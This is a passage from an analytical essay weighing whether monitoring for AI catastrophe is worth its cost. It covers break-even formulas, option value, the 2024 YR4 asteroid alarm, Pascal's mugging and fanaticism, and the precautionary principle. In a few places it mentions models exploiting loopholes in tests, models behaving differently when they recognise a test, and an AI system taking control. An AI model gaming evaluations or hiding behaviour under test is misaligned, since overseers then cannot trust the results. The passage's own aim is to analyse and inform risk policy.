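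Doubling m lowers the break-even probability about as much as doubling d does. A government with money left over might therefore do better to settle who has the authority to stop a dangerous deployment than to pay for another test. Tests are easier to fund and to publish papers about, so d may get all the attention.

Information can also be worthless because people would act without it. Suppose people could make the $1 billion response every year without waiting for an alarm. It averts a tenth of a $10 trillion loss, so it pays for itself whenever the yearly risk is above 0.1%. Above about 0.11%, it is also a better choice than monitoring. Anthropic similarly adopted safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Monitoring is more useful when the response is too expensive to make routinely, or when nobody can make it without more information, as when engineers have to find a flaw before they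 can repair it.

### Option value

The formula treats each year separately, but people learn from one year to the next, and that learning matters most when a mistake would be permanent. Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and another by the economist Henry, showed that decision-makers who expect to learn more should be warier of a step they cannot undo.

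OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that could either stay standing or become farmland. Clearing it is permanent, while keeping it leaves both choices open. Nobody yet knows what the forest is worth, since it might or might not contain valuable genetic information. In the chapter's example, keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not, and keeping it for now but clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose, to complete the example, that the two findings are equally likely and that clearing the forest at once is worth 200. The choices then have these expected values:

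- Clear it now: 200.
- Promise to keep it for good: half of 320 plus half of 60, or 190.
- Wait, find out, and then choose: half of 320 plus half of 140, or 230.

The option value is the 30 that waiting adds over clearing the forest, which is the better of the two commitments.

All of that 30 comes from being able to learn something and then choose differently. The OECD chapter states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that in a choice between full development and none, the option value can never exceed the value of information. A government that would ignore what it learned gets no option value from waiting.

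A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is in much the same position as the owner of the forest. Once it publishes them, it can never recall them, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy notes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But it can test the model on its own servers for another six months and still publish the weights afterwards.

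Decisions about AI development as a whole are harder, because both proceeding and delaying can cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter describes the same problem with global warming, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the change in climate may be permanent too. A government can lift a halt on AI after a year, but that won't help patients who died because medical progress was delayed. Nor can anyone undo the creation of an AI system that has taken control. Since that loss would be so much larger, option value seems to favour delaying the dangerous step as well as monitoring, rather than monitoring alone.

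How much of a problem a delay poses depends on what people would learn during it. If researchers can use existing models to test whether their methods of control work, a delay gives them time to find out before they proceed. If they can only learn this from the next generation of models, a halt postpones the evidence as well as the danger.

Option value may also matter less in practice than more ordinary questions. The OECD chapter cites work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than how much the forests were judged to be worth to the rest of the world. Adding an option value will not settle a disagreement between people whose estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, or of the loss from one, differ by a factor of a thousand.

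### Does expecting to learn more justify acting sooner?

Growing knowledge does not always favour early protection, though Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result might suggest that it does. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show this in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* by comparing two societies that use a substance which may turn out to be toxic. The risk is the same in both and grows with the total amount used, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. In one society nobody will learn anything new, while in the other scientists will refine their estimate of the harm before the second of two periods. They work out which society should cut its use more in the first period.

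A society that expects better information can postpone sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary, which Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act". But waiting adds to its exposure and leaves it a bigger risk to manage later, which favours "act then learn".

Which consideration wins depends on people's attitude to risk. If v is the function that turns consumption into well-being, economists define two measures from its derivatives:

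absolute risk aversion = −v″ / v′

prudence = −v‴ / v″

Gollier and colleagues prove that the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion is how much a person dislikes a gamble, and prudence is how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more now.

For one widely used family of functions, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where γ is a constant. The condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is above 1, in which case the prospect of better science is a reason to cut less at first. Gollier and colleagues call their condition restrictive but plausible. In a later survey, *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich conclude that the precautionary prescription has a weak economic basis once these other effects are included.

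The model assumes that harm builds up gradually, which is reasonable for people handing more and more authority to AI but a poor fit for a sudden takeover. It also assumes that science advances at the same rate whatever society does, whereas how much anyone learns about AI depends on which models companies build and what they let outsiders see. The result still shows that two popular arguments, "we will know more later, so wait" and "we will know more later, so act now", need further assumptions.

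### The evidence dilemma

For governments, this choice is the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, between acting too early and waiting too long. It is particularly hard with AI because the systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their dangers emerges slowly and is difficult to assess.

An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake on each side. Take the $100 billion restriction again, and suppose the yearly probability of catastrophe is either 5% or 0.1%, with even odds. If it is 5%, the restriction averts $250 billion of expected loss a year, a net gain of $150 billion. If it is 0.1%, the restriction averts only $5 billion, a net loss of $95 billion. Suppose also that a year of monitoring would reveal which probability is right. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring and the chance that a catastrophe cuts the decade short, the results are:

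| Policy | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Restrict now and never lift it | $275 billion |
| Monitor for a year, then restrict only if the danger is high | $675 billion |
| Restrict now, monitor, and lift the restriction after a year if the danger is low | $702.5 billion |

Restricting first is slightly better than waiting, but waiting would be slightly better if the higher probability were 3% instead of 5%. The expensive mistake is adopting a restriction that nobody can later remove, which costs more than $400 billion here. This is a reason to write restrictions that expire unless renewed.

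If learning the true probability took five years, waiting would be $137.5 billion worse than restricting first, and if nobody ever learned it, waiting would gain nothing. Faster learning therefore eases the dilemma, whether a government leans toward waiting or restricting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which collects points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, asks policymakers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers.

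Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remain voluntary. Testing before release has also become less reliable, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have a much better system for watching a rare danger, and they had to use it in early 2025. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It seemed to be between 40 and 90 metres wide. An asteroid that size could devastate a local area but would not threaten humanity. Automated systems soon found a small chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

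NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* records how the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting Earth changed. It was about 0.1% at the end of December, passed 1% in late January and reached 2.3% in early February. On 18 February it peaked at 3.1%, the highest figure NASA had ever given for an object of that size or larger. After observations on the following nights, NASA lowered it to 1.5% and then to 0.28%. By 24 February it was 0.004%.

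The probability rose because astronomers had narrowed down where the asteroid could be, not because it had changed course. They can only predict a region in which an asteroid will lie, and that region shrinks as they make more observations. While the Earth is still inside the region, it takes up a growing share of it, so the probability of impact rises. Usually the region then shrinks until the Earth is outside it, and the probability collapses. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this as a well-understood pattern. The drop does not make the 3.1% estimate a mistake, because if it was well calibrated, about one in 32 asteroids with the same estimate would hit.

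The alarm worked largely because people had agreed on the rules beforehand. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice when the probability of impact reaches 1%, and another if it falls back below that, according to its stand-down notice (IAWN, 2025). Crossing the threshold led only to more telescope time and some early planning, so a false alarm used few resources. Tracking continued after the alarm ended. When the asteroid faded from view, it had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and most people expected no further sightings until 2028. Astronomers found two brief chances to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that the results ruled out a collision.

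If the probability had kept rising, people could also have acted on the warning. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test whether it could deflect one. So m is above zero for asteroids, and nearly eight years' notice would have left time to use this method. But d is below 100% even for asteroids. In 2013 an asteroid the size of a house exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,600 people. Nobody had detected it beforehand because it approached from the daytime sky.

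AI is much harder to track than an asteroid. Astronomers can use the laws of motion to update the chance of impact with each new observation, and more observations eventually settle the question. Researchers have no comparable way to get from a model's score on a deception test to the chance of losing control, and new findings may leave people as far apart as they were. The tournament's experts and superforecasters argued for four months and barely changed their views. Testing can also change the behaviour being measured, because some models act differently when they recognise a test.

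The politics of AI risk also differ from those of asteroids. Anyone can look up NASA's list of threatening asteroids, and ESA made its own calculation of one asteroid's chance of impact, which peaked at 2.8%, compared with NASA's 3.1%. An AI company holds most of the evidence about its own models and may lose money if that evidence reveals a danger. No one profits from an approaching asteroid, and stopping one would not require a government to confront some of the world's richest companies. The public would also know the impact date in advance.

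The graduated response does carry over. If the first consequence of an AI alarm is a closer look rather than a halt, C stays low for the many alarms that come to nothing. But an AI alarm might leave months for that closer look, whereas the asteroid left years.

### What else the money could do

A programme can pass its break-even test and still be a poor choice, because the same money and people might do more good elsewhere. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argues that because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should devote most of their time to AI harms more urgent than existential risk.

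Brookings supported this by claiming that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, so there was plenty of time. That premise is out of date, since agents now do a good deal of routine research at the leading AI companies, but the point about limited resources doesn't depend on it. Brookings also accepted that research on misaligned models should continue, because fixing today's failures might provide clues to more dangerous ones. The disagreement is therefore about how much to spend on the distant danger, and hardly about whether to look for it.

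The break-even formula can account for this. Suppose every dollar spent on the best alternative would prevent $5 of harm. Each dollar spent on monitoring or response then costs $5 in forgone benefit, and the break-even probability rises from 0.07% to about 0.37%. Even this may understate the cost of the most specialised work, because the number of people who know how to test a model for deception is limited and a bigger budget does not immediately increase it.

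In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want resilience, "the most neglected component today", to become central to a broad portfolio of defences. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they do not want society's safety to depend on every model being well behaved.

Unlike monitoring, resilience can reduce the harm even when no warning comes. In the original example, monitoring averts a tenth of the loss 30% of the time, or 3% on average. A resilience programme with the same budget would do better if it reduced the loss by more than 3% in every catastrophe. Preparing hospitals to keep working through a cyberattack might well achieve this for some disasters. It is harder to believe that resilience would achieve it if an AI system had taken permanent control, because measures such as spare generators would do little to reduce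 the harm.

Nobody has shown that resilience measures reach 3% either. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, funding for them has increased, but large gaps remain in the evidence that they work. The two approaches also work better together, because a warning is more useful to a society that has prepared a response.

Kapoor and colleagues still see a role for monitoring. Their new research organisation, STABL, plans to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, with the stated aim of getting early warnings. They intend to test agents regularly on long, open-ended projects because they think most evaluations rely too much on tasks with easily checked answers. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected agents' research papers. If reviewers judge such papers more favourably in a later round, that will be the kind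 of evidence monitoring is meant to find.

### Gowers's eight million lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes the opposite case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains why he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, he writes, it would surely be worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

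The calculation multiplies 0.001 by a world population of just over eight billion. This is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 3% to 2.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 3% risk, the expected saving would be about 250,000 lives, which is still a great many but a much weaker claim about what mathematicians can do.

Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is also more ambitious than it sounds. If the superforecasters were right that the total risk is 0.38%, this would remove more than a quarter of it. The monitoring programme in the example averts 3% of the loss. If it also prevented 3% of extinctions, the total risk would have to be at least about 3.3%, slightly above the tournament experts' median, for the programme to achieve that cut.

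Gowers does not claim that mathematicians can deliver it. His claim is conditional, and he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular view. According to him, Tsimerman admits that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term, but thinks the situation needs everyone's help. The eight million lives are the value of success, and the calculation leaves out the probability of success.

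The same gap appears in economists' estimates of what society should be willing to pay. Charles Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's income per head. He also notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States effectively spent about 4% of its GDP on a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. These figures are strong evidence that large spending could be justified, but they don't show that any particular programme would remove the 1% risk.

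A defender of monitoring can fairly reply that the programme needs to reduce the risk by much less than Gowers's figure. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, the $200 million monitoring budget would save 40,000 lives there. To match this, monitoring would have to reduce the chance of extinction by only one in 200,000, which is 200 times smaller than Gowers's figure. But an effect that small is far below anything researchers could measure, because they can't compare what happens with and without the programme. The effect could even be negative, if clean test results encouraged a company to release something it would otherwise have held back.

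Researchers can at least check the steps in between. They can ask whether a test found something people did not already know, whether anybody changed a decision because of it, and whether the change made the system harder to misuse or easier to stop. The tests of Opus 4 pass part of this check, since their results changed Anthropic's decision about safeguards. This shows that test results can change what a company does when the response is fairly cheap. There is much less evidence that they would do so when the response is to give up a leading product. If a programme reports alarming results year after year and nobody changes anything, its m is probably close to zero, and so is the expected number of lives it saves.

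## Does expected-value reasoning give too much weight to tiny probabilities?

Expected-value reasoning can justify monitoring for a catastrophe of almost any probability if the loss would be large enough. Some philosophers think such an argument is flawed, because anyone could then justify almost anything by describing a large enough loss.

Multiplying a probability by the stakes seems sensible when the probability is ordinary. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, one charity saves one person for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, and many donors would choose it. The method becomes questionable when the probability is far smaller and the stakes far larger.

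### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believers give up some finite pleasures for a chance of eternal happiness. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, is infinite. He concluded that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist.

The best-known reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection, which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces back to Diderot. A slight chance of infinite reward is as good a reason to worship any other god who might offer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* adds that the reward could come from a machine, and that a perverse god might punish those who bet on him. All these options have infinite expected value, so Pascal's calculation cannot rank them.

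Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, devised a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

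Such a number takes only a few characters to write down, so a threat can become vastly bigger without becoming much more complicated. Standard formal methods lower a hypothesis's probability only for being complicated. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that reasoned this way. A person would dismiss the stranger's threat, but tiny differences between the probabilities of such stories might determine everything the AI did.

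Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. In return the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain in happy days is

(1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99.

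In the thought experiment "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger will almost certainly not deliver, but he hands over the wallet because the promised reward is large enough to give the trade a positive expected value. If he had been a thousand times more sceptical, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as much.

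### Fanaticism, and the cost of rejecting it

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any guaranteed finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good that would be better to have at that probability. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) includes the equivalent for harms, which is that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Anyone who uses expected value and puts no limit on how good or bad things can get is committed to fanaticism.

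Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

One argument that expected-value reasoning gives too much weight to tiny probabilities comes from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had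 a less than one in 10²¹ chance of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

The person can respond in three ways. They can refuse one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. They can accept every trade, which is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's terms and roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical. Or they can deny that the last ticket must be better than the first just because each ticket is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and recklessness implausible, and leave the third option largely to other philosophers.

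Wilkinson imagines someone who prefers a certain modest good to a tiny chance of a vast one, and who judges choices by the total value of the world, including its past. This person doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. If their uncertainty has a suitable, very wide spread, the gamble gives at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and sometimes a better one, so they should take the gamble. But they also know that if they learned how well life went there, they would return to the safe option whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational, and that accepting fanaticism is less bad. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism can't be maintained in full generality.

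However, fanaticism has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that this suggests we should spend all our effort chasing infinite value. Barrett doubts that the many-gods objection prevents this, because it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances on each side always balanced exactly.

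### Bounded utility

One way to refuse the mugger is to limit how valuable any outcome can be. If no number of extra days can be worth more to Pascal than a trillion times the value of one ordinary happy day, then at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's offer has an expected value of at most a trillion ÷ 10 quadrillion, or 0.0001 of a day, and Pascal should keep his wallet.

The difficulty with bounded utility is that enormous benefits hardly matter near the upper limit. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life is very close to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin toss. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone with bounded utility may have to prefer the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

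How close the world is to the limit on value may also depend on things nobody can affect. If life went very well in some distant galaxy long ago, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty today might add almost no value. A limit on how bad things can get seems even less plausible, since an extra year of suffering is no milder because many others came before it.

A bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be, would weaken the case for monitoring AI only if the limit were so low that eight billion deaths counted as hardly worse than, say, a hundred million.

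### Ignoring small probabilities

Another solution is a negligibility threshold, a probability below which people ignore a risk however bad the outcome would be. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. Part of Monton's reasoning, as Wilkinson reports it, is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet.

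Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their low-probability bets can be worthwhile when taken together. This reply fits extinction poorly, because humanity could not make up for the loss later. But a society that guards against several unrelated catastrophes does spread its bets to some extent.

The threshold is also hard to choose. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists objections to such rules, including that they are arbitrary and that very improbable events are sometimes important.

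A deeper problem is that people can divide one risk into many small ones. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a probability threshold for ignoring risks either makes people ignore risks they shouldn't, even somebody's certain death, or is unusable by people with limited time and information. Suppose a chemical leak is certain to kill exactly one of a city's ten million residents, and each has a one in ten million chance of being the victim. Officials who ignore any risk below one in a million, and assess residents one at a time, will ignore a certain death. They could add the risks together first, but then they would have to know which other small risks to include.

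AI risk can also look negligible when it is divided into small parts. If there were 1,000 separate routes to extinction, each with a probability of one in a million, the total would be about 0.1%, but someone who considered the routes separately might dismiss them all. Dividing the risk by time has a similar effect. The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, or one in a million a week. Someone using Buffon's threshold would take the risk over the whole period seriously but ignore the risk in each year.

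Beckstead and Thomas consider a more careful rule called tail discounting. It ranks the possible results of a choice from worst to best and ignores a small, fixed amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. Small risks at the bad end add up, so dividing a risk into smaller ones makes no difference. But the rule still gives strange results near the threshold, since someone following it would rather create one life with a probability just above the threshold than 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise version either becomes fanatical again or produces circular preferences, where A is better than B, B than C, and C than A.

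### Beliefs that shrink as the stakes grow

Pascal could also become more sceptical as the promise grows. Suppose he gives a promise of N happy days a probability of k ÷ N, for some small number k. The promise's expected value is N × k ÷ N = k happy days, however large N is. If he lowers the probability faster than this, bigger promises are worth less to him than smaller ones.

There is a reason to think this way when N is a number of people. If N people's lives depend on one person's decision, very few people can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should suspect a mistake or a trick. Yudkowsky also considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that would take a lot of computation to simulate, but he called this a "hack". Someone who took it seriously might have to conclude that the galaxies are only lights on a painted backdrop, because that would take less computation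 to simulate.

Too steep a probability penalty prevents people from learning from evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone who began with a probability below one in a googolplex would still have to reject the offer as bogus, because no evidence they could see would be strong enough. Their nonzero probability would technically satisfy Cromwell's rule, but they still could not change their mind. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post that defends extreme disbelief in muggers, accepts that this approach still permits some long-shot gambles and that evidence may weaken the disbelief.

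This penalty gives little reason to dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe, because it applies to the claim that one particular person will decide the fate of billions, not to the claim that billions are in danger. A larger population, for example, does not make an asteroid less likely to hit the Earth.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that scientific ignorance could have an effect similar to that of the huge number made up in the mugging. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), he considers catastrophes whose probabilities have "fat tails", meaning that the probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

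Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing 1 unit, a 1/4 chance of losing 2, a 1/8 chance of losing 4, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many of them, so the expected loss is infinite. If the probability fell by a factor of ten each time the loss doubled, the expected loss would be finite.

Weitzman argues that tails become fatter when scientists are unsure about the basic structure of a problem. They do not know which probability distribution is right, so they must average over several, and the most pessimistic ones largely determine the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. More data reduces the effect but does not remove it.

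The other ingredient is risk aversion. On a common assumption in economics, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) to people who consume C, where γ is a positive constant. Its value rises without limit as C approaches zero. Now write C as e^(−y), so that a larger y means a worse catastrophe. The extra unit is then worth e^(γy). If the probability of y falls only as a power of y, such as y^(−k), each level of catastrophe contributes about

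e^(γy) × y^(−k).

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so these contributions keep growing and their total is infinite. This result, called the dismal theorem, implies that people today should give up almost anything to make the worst futures slightly less poor, if these assumptions hold.

Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. The expected loss is finite if the tail is thin enough, or if an extra unit of consumption never becomes infinitely valuable. The loss may also have a ceiling. If only people alive today count, a catastrophe can kill at most about eight billion, so expected deaths cannot exceed eight billion times its probability. A ceiling makes the expected loss finite, but the answer may then depend heavily on which ceiling is chosen.

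An infinite expected loss would in any case be a poor guide to policy. If AI, pandemics and climate change all had one, the theorem could not help a government divide its budget among them, just as Pascal's calculation cannot help anyone choose between gods. Weitzman replied to his critic in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), but wrote in a 2011 article that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities. The useful idea for AI is that ignorance about the worst outcomes is itself a reason for concern, and so a reason to collect evidence about them.

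### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

People often dismiss worries about AI as a Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *Pascal's mugging* objects that the term requires a very small probability as well as high stakes. Most published estimates for AI are nowhere near small enough:

| Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3% | Extinction by AI by 2100, according to the tournament's AI experts |
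| 0.38% | The same, according to its superforecasters |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's threshold |
| 1 in 100,000 | A threshold that Beckstead and Thomas use as an example |
| 1 in a million | The level below which Chappell would accept ignoring the risk |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | Pascal's estimate that the mugger will deliver |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is 38 times Buffon's threshold, the highest in the table, and 38 trillion times Pascal's estimate. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* contrasts the one-in-a-million dangers for which people wear seat belts with probabilities such as 10⁻²⁰. By that standard, AI risk belongs in the first category.

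These estimates may be badly wrong. The college graduates' median answer of 1 in 30 million is below all three thresholds. Anyone who believes the probability is that low after thinking it through can fairly say that the argument relies on the size of the loss to make up for a tiny probability. But they need a reason for their number, just as someone who says 3% does.

### The chance that one programme makes the difference

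A catastrophe can be fairly likely even if any particular attempt to prevent it will almost certainly make no difference. If the $200 million monitoring programme in the earlier example would prevent 3% of extinctions by AI, then on the superforecasters' estimate, the chance that it prevents extinction in a given year is 3% of one in 20,000, or about one in 670,000. A donor who gives $200 provides one-millionth of the budget, and their share of that chance is about one in 670 billion.

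That number looks much more like the mugger's, and under a strict threshold, the donor would keep the money. If every donor followed this rule, there would be no programme, even though it might be well worth funding as a whole. The forum's topic page makes a similar comparison with voting, which is not usually considered a Pascal's mugging even though one vote is very unlikely to decide an election.

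The donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny only because it is a share of the whole programme's larger chance. This isn't true in Pascal's mugging, where the mugger would be no more likely to have magic powers if a million people gave him their wallets. So if people ignore probabilities below some threshold, they should apply that threshold to the programme as a whole, preferably over all the years it will run.

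This defence still depends on the 3%, which is an assumption. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities therefore does not defeat the case for reducing extinction risk. A reduction of that size would again be too small to measure.

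### Counting only people alive today

Arguments for reducing extinction risk are more vulnerable to this objection when they count everyone who might ever live. If ten quadrillion people could live in the future, even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them would be worth as much as saving ten lives. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses similar reasoning to ask for a free pint. He doesn't need to claim magical powers, because everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

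The case for monitoring doesn't depend on counting those future people. On the superforecasters' estimate, the programme would save an average of about 12,000 of today's eight billion people each year. Including false alarms, it would cost about $220 million a year, or roughly $18,000 per life saved, far less than the $10 million or so at which US policymakers value a life. Even if they counted only the 340 million people in the United States, the cost would be about $430,000 per life.

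The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', which lowers the worldwide cost to roughly $2,300 per life. Monitoring would therefore be a better use of money than a charity that saves a life for $5,000 if the experts are right, but not if the superforecasters are. The choice depends on the probability, unlike in Pascal's mugging, where the mugger can always offset a lower probability by promising a larger reward.

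The objection is still partly right. At $10 million per life, a $200 million programme has to save only 20 people on average to be worth its cost, which it would do by reducing the chance of extinction by one in 400 million. Supporters of almost any AI safety proposal could claim that much, and nobody could prove them wrong. Expected value is therefore a poor way to choose between monitoring programmes unless their supporters can show what each would detect and who would act on it.

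The same arithmetic can also justify much more than monitoring. The $100 billion restriction in the earlier example averted half of the expected loss. On the superforecasters' estimate, it would save an average of 200,000 lives a year, worth 20 times its cost at $10 million each. But about 60 million people die each year, and if the restricted AI systems would have prevented even 1% of those deaths, the restriction would lead to 600,000 more deaths a year. It would then do more harm than good on the superforecasters' estimate, though not on the experts' estimate, which implies 1.6 million lives saved a year.

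## What does the precautionary principle add?

Expected-value reasoning needs a probability, and people disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The precautionary principle can guide decisions without one. It is a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protective measures before the science is settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces much of its appeal to cases like asbestos, where proof of a link with lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage.

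The rules vary a lot in strength. A mild one is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard not to see this as a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending a cost-effective measure. It is still a useful reply to an official who wants to do nothing about AI until researchers prove that people could lose control of it. But it doesn't identify which measures are cost-effective, so somebody still has to compare costs and benefits.

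The *Wingspread Statement* came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, organised by the Science and Environmental Health Network. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that its model was safe, whereas otherwise the public might have to show that it was dangerous.

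Nobody could meet that burden in full. *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007) points out that a company would have to prove that its product has no harmful effects, including those nobody has thought of. It can show only that the product lacks the harms that risk assessors have identified. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends shifting the burden because firms then know that they must research the risks. That seems a good reason in the case of AI, where the companies hold most of the evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that the risk is zero.

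Ahteensuu also counts pre-sale testing and requests for more scientific information as precautionary measures. Monitoring can therefore be the precaution the principle calls for, as well as a way to find out whether stronger precautions are necessary.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Neither declaration is precise enough to settle a hard case. Philosophers who want a more exact rule for catastrophes often turn to maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. It requires them to rank the possible outcomes but not to assign probabilities.

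The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome, 6, is better than 5. If the scenario in which the options yield 7 and 15 had a 99% probability, this choice would be absurd.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under four conditions, which he based partly on John Rawls's criteria. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

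*Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.* AI comes close to meeting this condition. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, but their argument against the published estimates helps show that it does.

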